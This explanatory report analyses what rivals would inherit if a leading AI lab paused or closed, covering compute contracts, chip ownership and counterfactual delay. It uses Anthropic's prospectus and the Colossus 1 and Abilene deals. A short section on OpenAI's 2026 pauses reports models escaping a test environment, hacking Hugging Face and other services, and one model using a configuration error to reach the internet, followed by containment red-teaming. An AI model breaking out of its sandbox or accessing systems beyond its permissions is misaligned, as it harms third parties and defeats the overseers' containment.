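# Compute or ideas: what would limit the replacement of a departing AI lab

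## What would have to be replaced if a leading AI lab stopped?

A frontier lab develops artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each trains a model, sells access to it, and spends the income and investors' money on training a better one. Campaigners, researchers and some of the labs have discussed whether this work should slow down or stop, because they think more capable systems could be dangerous.

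A leading lab could also withdraw on its own, meaning it would stop developing more capable models, temporarily or permanently. It might do so by choice, or because it ran out of money or came into conflict with a government. People disagree about how much a withdrawal would slow AI development. The effect depends largely on what rivals would have to replace. They might take over the lab's chips and customers and continue at nearly the same pace, or they might have depended on its discoveries more than outsiders could see.

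### The inputs of a frontier lab

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the fullest public account of a leading AI lab's finances and obligations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed this prospectus with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public.

The main physical input is compute, the computing capacity a lab uses to develop and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Research compute goes to experiments and training. Much of the rest goes to inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. A lab doesn't have to own any of this hardware. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for its infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and the big cloud companies among them sell competing AI models.

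Anthropic's holdings, then, are largely contracts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion possible under arrangements that name no fixed sum. Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for compute and infrastructure, and about half of the long-term commitments fall due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Some run much longer, such as an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's contracts with its customers are far less binding. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Just five of them brought in a quarter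 of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, singled out these figures as the most striking in the filing. The cash would cover only about a seventh of its commitments, and the rest has to come from future revenue and new investment. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

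Anthropic also had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Its commitments amount to roughly $170 million of planned spending per employee, nearly all of it on machines and the buildings around them. But an input's price is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Some of what the staff know about both is written down, as code, records of experiments and recipes for mixing data. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. It includes sensing early that a line of experiments is a dead end and probably also keeping a large training run on course. Such runs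 can last months and cost many millions of dollars, and Anthropic gives investors no guarantee that any of them will succeed, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

According to newmoney, Anthropic also considers its company culture decisive for its success and fears that the departure of senior staff could undermine it. Culture is even harder to transfer, because a rival that hires a few members of a team does not acquire the way the whole team works together.

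The remaining inputs are computer files. Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the finished model. Training data are the texts, images and records the model learns from. Practice environments are simulated tasks, such as fixing a bug in a software project, in which a model improves by making attempts and being scored. Anyone who obtains these files can copy them at almost no cost, so labs rely on secrecy, security and law to protect them. Anthropic lists hostile states and insiders among those who might take its models and proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab's unpublished files and methods, together with its staff's experience, make up its private knowledge, which its rivals lack.

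More of what a lab knows is moving from its researchers' heads into its files, because labs now use their own models to do research. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint. Research judgment has moved more slowly. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better in 51% of cases, and the one from the best model of April 2026 as better in 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. The grader came from the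 same family as the models it graded, so the results need some caution, but they suggest that the best human judgment had not yet passed into the models' weights. As more of it does, a departing lab would take more away by locking up its files and pass more on by selling them.

### Four forms of withdrawal

What reaches others depends on how the lab stops.

| Form | What the lab does | What it releases for others to use |
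|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops work on stronger models for a time and keeps its staff, contracts and files | Rivals receive none of its assets, only time to catch up and a chance to win its customers. |
| End of training | Stops for good but goes on selling its existing models | Research compute becomes free if the lab's contracts let it pass the capacity on, and researchers who want to build new models look for other jobs. |
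| Sale or merger | Hands the business to another company | A single buyer receives nearly everything, including weights and methods, except for the employees who choose to leave. |
| Full closure | Ceases to operate | The owners of the chips can rent them to anyone, customers and staff disperse, and the files go to a purchaser or to nobody. |

A pause leaves rivals with the least, if the lab can afford it. Anthropic's revenue follows usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit, so it would still have to pay those costs whether its chips were used to train new models, used for safety research or left idle.

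A lab that stopped training new models but kept selling its old ones probably could not sustain that arrangement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure partly reflects customers who switch to the newest Claude model because it is available and might otherwise have stayed with the older one. But rivals would keep releasing better models, and a lab with no new models and ten-year cloud contracts could soon need a buyer.

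A sale and a closure differ most in what happens to the lab's private knowledge. The buyer of a whole lab gets the chips, the people who know how to use them and their files, and may continue the program under another name. After a closure, the hardware is just as useful to its next user, but the knowledge is split among whoever hires the staff.

### Binding constraints and counterfactual delay

Whether the released inputs do rivals any good depends on what the rivals are short of. Suppose a town has two bakeries. In the first, each oven can bake 100 loaves an hour and each baker can prepare 50, so that

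loaves per hour = the smaller of (100 × ovens) and (50 × bakers).

With two ovens and six bakers, the bakery can bake only 200 loaves, although its bakers could prepare 300. Ovens are its binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage limits progress, so more of the other inputs would add little. When the second bakery closes and the first takes over its two ovens, output rises only to 300 loaves, because six bakers cannot prepare more. Bakers are now the binding constraint, and the fourth oven stands idle.

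Chips correspond to the ovens, and researchers with their knowledge to the bakers. Research is more flexible than baking, since people who are short of chips can design smaller experiments, and people with chips to spare can try more ideas and think less about each. But the bottleneck does shift, as Amdahl's law in computer science describes, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude models wrote most of the code. The company also reports far more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue, but it does not say whether it lacks chips or people's attention. A rival that inherited only chips would be helped much more if the shortage is of chips.

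Suppose the closed bakery in the same town would have introduced rye bread in June, and the surviving one, which has to work out the recipe for itself, introduces it in September. The closure has caused a counterfactual delay of three months. For AI, counterfactual delay is how much later the world reaches a given capability because a lab withdrew. Nobody can observe both the date with the lab and the date without it, so any figure for the delay is partly an estimate.

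### Catching up is a different matter from going further

People often confuse how soon rivals would reach the level the lab had already reached with how far they would fall short of where it would have gone next. Counterfactual delay is about the second question.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between them. Lab A advances one capability level every six months. Lab B, its nearest rival, advances at the same rate but is six months behind. In January of year 1, A reaches level 10, B reaches level 9, and A stops.

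| What happens | Level 10 | Level 11 | Level 12 | Delay at level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continues after all | January, year 1 | July, year 1 | January, year 2 | none |
| A stops; B keeps its old pace | July, year 1 | January, year 2 | July, year 2 | 6 months |
| A stops; B gets A's chips and needs four months per level | May, year 1 | September, year 1 | January, year 2 | none |
| A stops; B has no one to follow after level 10 and needs nine months per level | July, year 1 | April, year 2 | January, year 3 | 12 months |

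B matches A's last model in July whether the delay at level 12 is six months or twelve. So how quickly rivals copy a leader's best model is weak evidence about what they would do without the leader. They may have been quick because the leader had already shown which approach worked.

The delay also depends on how many labs are in the lead. If a third lab were tied with A, it would still reach level 11 in July, and A's withdrawal would cause no delay unless that lab had also been drawing on A's work.

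### The two positions

On one view, a lab that withdraws alone gains almost no time, because its chips and customers pass to rivals. Anthropic made a similar argument for a coordinated pause in June 2026. It wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks necessary, and that whoever continued while others paused could take the lead. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) states more bluntly, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. He recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. After reading the prospectus in October, thezvi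 concluded that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own.

None of them includes an estimate of the delay. The failure of the 2023 letter is evidence about how willing labs are to stop, but it is little evidence about what would happen if one did. Anthropic's argument is about who leads and who gets to deliberate, so it is compatible with a delay of some months. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in having reasons not to stop alone. Its critics reply that a lone pause could also prompt other labs and governments to act.

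The argument about delay itself appears more openly on internet forums about AI risk. One contributor compared AI with the telephone, which several inventors were close to when Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office first. On this view, inventions arrive when the underlying technology is ready. For AI, that technology is large clusters of chips, and somebody will build the models as long as manufacturers keep shipping chips. Investors would fund new ventures, and the staff of a closed lab would start some of them. Anthropic's description of its own research gives some support to this view. Anthropic wrote that ideas that change the whole field come years apart, and that progress in between depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how fast.

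The opposing view is that few organizations can lead and the rest largely follow. Its defenders on the same forums prefer the Manhattan Project to the telephone as a comparison. They argue that money, talent and leaders determined to reach a distant goal seldom come together in one place, and that a company with only money will scale up what others have already proved. They cite o1, the 2024 model with which OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, could teach a model to reason at length before answering. Plenty of researchers elsewhere had toyed with the idea, but the defenders say the large investments came only after OpenAI demonstrated it. Another contributor adds that breakthroughs often came from a handful of people whose direction was unpopular until it worked.

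The o1 episode fits both views. The idea was evidently within reach of others, but somebody had to go first, and the dispute is over how long the others would have waited. The boldest claims for the second view concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopping together (one contributor guessed at five to ten years), whereas the loss of one would leave two experienced leaders at work. Some of these arguments also date from a time when Meta, despite its resources, seemed unable to match OpenAI's GPT-4. By autumn 2026 even freely downloadable models trailed the closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. This weakens the claim that everyone else is far behind, but not the claim that they are following the leaders.

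## Who controls a leading lab's chips, and what happens to them if it stops?

If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped, cloud providers would still own nearly all the chips it had been using, and the rental contracts would largely determine who could use them next. Google and Meta own most of the hardware that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division use, so they could reassign it in-house.

### How much compute the leading labs use

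Labs do not publish counts of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the fullest public estimates, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX).

The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses the total performance of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. A chip's value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Real performance varies with the task, and a chip counts in full even when it is idle.

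| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the world if 16 million H100e were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
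| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

The last two columns divide the medians by two estimates of the world total from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI concluded that the five labs together probably used less than half. The last column shows 51% because it doesn't account for the effect of slower installation on DeepMind and Meta, which would also have fewer working chips. Including that effect brings the figure down to a little under half.

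Epoch AI estimated each lab's chips differently, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed that its compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia had been selling. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, was 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. It multiplied 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100e per megawatt, a rate that allows for the less efficient Trainium2 chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival's size, and Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in this estimate.

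The figure for DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimated that 69% of that was running. It assigned 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, but thought that anything from a third to two-thirds was plausible. Meta's estimate has the same weakness, because the systems that recommend posts and advertisements use perhaps half of Meta's compute. SpaceXAI's estimate is firmer because SpaceX has disclosed the chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two large data centers near Memphis. For every lab, Epoch AI drew the uncertain inputs at random many times and reported the median result and the range that contained 90% of the results.

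The two largest tenants have probably increased their shares since then. Anthropic went from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million during 2025 and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled, while the world's total compute tripled. Some forecasters expected each lab to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the two labs began with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% in about two and a half years. A later withdrawal would then release a larger part of the total than an early one.

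### Owners and tenants

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that specializes in AI). Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

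Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. DeepMind has to share Google's compute with advertising, search and other products, and about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to the cloud business, where Anthropic is a customer. If DeepMind stopped, Google could reassign some 1.6 million H100 equivalents without breaking any contract. It would have to choose between using them for its own products and renting them to DeepMind's competitors. Meta, which owned about a tenth of the world total, has no established cloud business, so it would probably find it easier to use its chips for recommendation systems than to rent them out. SpaceX owns most of the chips SpaceXAI uses and has already shown that it will rent capacity to competing labs, including Anthropic.

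Another company can also sit between the chips' owner and the lab. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of the neocloud CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If a lab gave up CoreWeave chips that it rented through Microsoft, Microsoft would probably decide how to use them next, and CoreWeave would keep collecting rent from Microsoft.

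Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has begun to lease chips and place them in data centers that other companies operate for it, an arrangement between renting and owning. This keeps its commitments for chips separate from its commitments for buildings, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes. Anthropic can therefore reserve space early and choose the chips later. If it stopped, it would have two sets of leases to get out of, and an empty data center hall with a power connection might be as valuable to a rival as the chips.

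### What the contracts allow

Labs reserve computing capacity for long periods. OpenAI reportedly relies mostly on long-term contracts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis says five-year contracts are typical for the industry. Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft and Google run to 2033 and its agreement with Amazon runs to 2036, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

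All three are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, besides the $110 billion for Amazon. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it must pay the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. Payments fall due only as the provider delivers the capacity, so construction delays also delay payment.

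Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the provider seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, though it may also drop any capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Deciding to stop developing AI would not allow it to end them. The main exception is the SpaceX agreements, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, about 80% of $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters figures cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

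Other commitments are less firm. Of the $895.4 billion total, $213.8 billion either comes with a right to terminate or depends on a condition, such as the provider finding finance, a building or a permit, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis of the revised prospectus by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay all but $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. By November 10, total commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

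The most important question for rivals is whether a lab may transfer its capacity to another company. It could assign the contract to that company, or keep the contract and sublet the chips. Published accounts of Anthropic's contracts focus on payment and cancellation, and it remains unclear whether Anthropic may assign or sublet its capacity.

Suppose a lab has reserved a chip for five years at $2 an hour and then stops, when new customers are paying $3. If the lab may sublet, it can make a profit of $1 an hour and choose its tenant, perhaps picking a hospital over a competing lab. If subletting is barred, the owner would gain by agreeing with the lab to cancel the contract, then renting the chip to whoever pays most. If the market price fell to $1, the owner would prefer to hold the lab to the contract. A lab that wanted to keep chips from its rivals could keep paying and leave them idle,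 unless the contract lets the owner use idle capacity.

A lab that runs out of money cannot do this, and its providers would have to rely on their contractual rights in a default. The minimum payments entitle them to payment, but as Zinner points out, they don't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Some providers have further protection. Amazon has lent Anthropic $6.2 billion, which it can recover at maturity by reducing what it owes Anthropic under other agreements. Separately, a company set up for the purpose bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, that company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would have a strong interest in finding another tenant before the lenders called on its guarantee.

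Much less is publicly known about OpenAI's contracts than about Anthropic's, because OpenAI has filed for a share offering confidentially. CoreWeave has disclosed OpenAI contracts worth $22 billion, but readers can learn little from that total about who may use the chips if OpenAI leaves. Even large agreements can stay out of the public record. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX justified not filing its agreements with Anthropic by citing the 90-day exit. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of its filings with the securities regulator.

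### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

A lab that pauses keeps its contracts and therefore its chips. OpenAI did this briefly twice in 2026. One pause came after its models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules.

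The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company had shifted resources toward safety.

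The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This time OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models internally, and it resumed both their internal use and their reinforcement learning on October 1, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Some of its chips stayed in use during the pause, because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that it could find the weak points, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

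There is no public sign that OpenAI returned capacity to a cloud provider during either pause or moved chips from research to serving customers, though it may have moved some chips without announcing it. Returning capacity would have made little sense, because OpenAI expected to need it again within weeks and might not have been able to replace it. The pauses were too short for any competitor to gain compute from them.

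A year-long pause would be harder to sustain, mainly because of its cost. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of the year, less than a third of such spending went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If that split still held, compute for training, research and internal use cost about $6.6 billion a quarter, and Anthropic would have to keep paying most of that during a pause. It also had $70.7 billion of obligations due in the 12 months after September. Revenue at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion a year, would cover nearly all of these obligations for as long as customers stayed, but not salaries and other costs. Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, so it could afford to keep its chips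 through a pause of several quarters, while a small lab with the same kind of contracts could not.

### When a lab stops for good

A lab that stopped training but kept selling its models would have a lot of spare research compute. For Anthropic, two-thirds of its fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 800,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI used in total. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so its research half was about 870,000 H100e.

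Rivals might not get these chips soon. Anthropic runs all its work on a single pool of compute and reports that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, so it would probably turn some of the research chips over to customers first. That would still help rivals a little, because those customers would not be competing for capacity elsewhere. Later, as its models aged and customers left, Anthropic would have more spare chips and less income to pay for them, and would face growing pressure to sublet them or negotiate a release.

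If the lab were sold, the buyer would normally want its chip contracts too. If the buyer acquires the whole company, the lab can keep those contracts under its new owner, unless they give the provider a right to object. Providers with that right would have a lot of influence over who buys the lab. Amazon or Google could also buy the lab, and would then own both the lab and the chips it uses.

If the lab closed completely, the owners would recover the chips once the contracts ended or the lab defaulted. Disputes over unpaid minimum payments could last for years, but the chips need not sit idle in the meantime, because owners lose money every day they go unused. Amazon's Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Amazon would be unlikely to wait for a court to settle the whole debt before looking for another customer.

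### Who would take the chips

Demand for compute was strong in late 2026, so other users would quickly take up any chips a lab released. Rental prices are the clearest evidence of this demand. A one-year rental of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, and by August 2025 customers who signed for three years were paying about $1.30. But the hourly price of renting Nvidia-type chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

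Later deals suggest that the shortage continued. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times what long-term customers paid in August 2025. The comparison is rough because the contracts may differ in length and included services. But Anthropic also reported that the $5.0 billion of compute it bought under short-term commitments in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Its total compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

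These prices give owners a good reason to want their chips back. In November, an unconfirmed report circulated that SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

Other frontier labs would be strong bidders for the chips, because they have money and have been growing faster than the rest of the industry, but they would have competition. At the end of 2025, more than half of the world's AI compute was used for something other than the frontier labs' work, probably including smaller labs' models, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and recommendation systems. If the other four labs in the table had taken over all of Anthropic's chips at that time, their combined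 compute would have risen by 24%. If all other users of AI compute had shared the chips in proportion to what they already used, the four labs' compute would have risen by only 8% to 11%. For OpenAI's chips, the increases would have been 40% and 12% to 17%. The actual increase would probably fall between the two cases, and nearer the higher one if the labs outbid everybody else.

The type of chip would also affect which companies could use a departing lab's chips. Many companies already run their software on Nvidia chips and could take over the lab's quickly. Anthropic may have been using more than half of all Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and a new user might first have to adapt its software to them. OpenAI has agreed to use Trainium chips, which makes it a possible next user. Google's own chips would suit DeepMind best, and Google could reassign them to DeepMind without looking for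 a customer.

In 2025, the world's stock of AI compute was growing each month by about as much as Anthropic's entire fleet. This growth makes it plausible that others would absorb a departing lab's chips. It also limits how much they would gain, because a rival with enough money could get a similar number of new chips by waiting a little longer.

Capacity that has not been built yet is less certain to reach a rival. Some of Anthropic's providers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build data centers, and Anthropic warns investors that this capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that finance becomes unavailable. Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. He competes with such companies to rent out compute, so his claim calls for some caution. But if he is even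 partly right, a provider that lost Anthropic as a customer might be unable to build the data center it had planned. A rival could move into a finished data center within weeks or months, but it would probably have to sign a long contract before anyone would pay to complete an unfinished one.

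## How quickly have chips and data centers passed from one AI company to another?

In 2026, a large cluster of running chips passed from one lab to another in a month or two, and a developer in Texas found a new tenant for an unbuilt data center extension about three weeks after news broke that OpenAI didn't want it. No lab had withdrawn in either case, and the capacity moved because one company had less use for it than another. But these deals, and a smaller one in Norway, are the closest evidence of how fast a departing lab's compute could reach its rivals.

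### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, to train its Grok models. Elon Musk said that xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 when he agreed to rent out the older site, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Musk had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used AI chips), and says that Anthropic would have access to it within the month. Anthropic raised several usage limits for customers the same day, citing this and other recent deals.

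The night before the announcement, xAI told software developers that it would shut down eight of its models on May 15. Willison wondered whether those models had been running in Colossus 1. If they had, that hints at how fast xAI cleared the site, because it needed only ten days to move its remaining customers off those models. The move badly annoyed some of those customers.

The price came out two weeks later, when SpaceX filed for its own share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came into service. The total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The fee covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, though some news reports treat it as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. Together the two sites gave Anthropic roughly 325,000 GPUs,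 according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote on May 20 that the company would add GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip, in Colossus 2 throughout June, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports.

The rent is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, or, if a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, about $3.30 per H100e-hour. That is well below the roughly $4.50 that Google later agreed to pay SpaceX, probably partly because most of Anthropic's chips were older. Before the filing, analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated that Colossus 1 could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. By that estimate, Colossus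 1 accounts for a third to two-fifths of the $15 billion annual rent.

The same analysts estimate that Colossus 1 contains about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Together these are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or about a fifth of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and two-fifths of what SpaceXAI was using then. Anthropic therefore expected to increase its compute by about a fifth in a month, using hardware that a competitor had built for itself.

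SpaceX's accounts suggest that the chips arrived. One customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or $1.68 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than the full rent agreed in the spring. The payments don't prove that Anthropic used the chips, but it was turning customers away for lack of compute, so it had little reason to leave chips idle.

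Originally, either company could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Later amendments raised the rent to about $3.1 billion a month starting in December and the maximum total to $120.5 billion. They also delayed the earliest notice date to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. SpaceX could therefore have all the capacity back by about the middle of 2027.

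### Abilene and Narvik

OpenAI's flagship data center campus is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe owns it, and Oracle leases it and fills it with servers for OpenAI. From mid-2025, the three companies discussed expanding the campus from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2 gigawatts. The Business Times reported in early March 2026 that the talks had failed over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs (*Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*). Relations between Oracle and Crusoe had also suffered after winter weather damaged cooling equipment and put buildings out of service for days.

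Meta was already considering the site by then. Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and was helping to bring Meta in, because it wanted the new buildings to use its chips rather than AMD's. But by late March Microsoft had agreed to lease the site, about 700 megawatts next to the existing campus, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Neither company published a price.

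The lease is for more than twice the power of Colossus 1, but we can infer little from it about how soon anyone could compute there, because OpenAI had never used the extension. Microsoft took over a place in the queue for land, buildings and electricity, and the construction still had to be done. OpenAI also wasn't shrinking. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI executive, said the company had chosen to put the additional capacity in other locations, and Oracle's larger agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI stayed on track. Abilene does show that two of the richest technology companies wanted a lab's place as soon as it became free, and that a chip supplier was willing to pay to speed up the handover. If a lab withdrew, its suppliers would have the same reason to look for a new tenant.

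The deal in Narvik, Norway, is weaker evidence. In 2025, OpenAI, the data center company Nscale and the investor Aker announced a 230-megawatt site there, about half of which OpenAI was to take. OpenAI and Nscale never agreed on terms. Techzine reports that in the spring of 2026 Microsoft took over the capacity and enlarged its own agreement at the campus by more than 30,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. This deal also had no public price.

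But OpenAI still expected to use the Narvik site. It planned to rent the capacity from Microsoft under an existing $250 billion cloud contract. A spokesperson said this was cheaper than dealing with Nscale directly. The main change was that Microsoft would be the intermediary between OpenAI and Nscale, as it already is between its own customers and CoreWeave. Narvik therefore provides almost no evidence of how fast a rival can take over a lab's compute.

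Of the three cases, only Colossus 1 involved working chips moving between competing labs. That transfer was large and took weeks.

### Why some clusters suit one job and not another

xAI had its own difficulties with Colossus 1, and a rival that inherited a cluster could run into them too. They arise mostly in large training runs, because of the way the chips work together.

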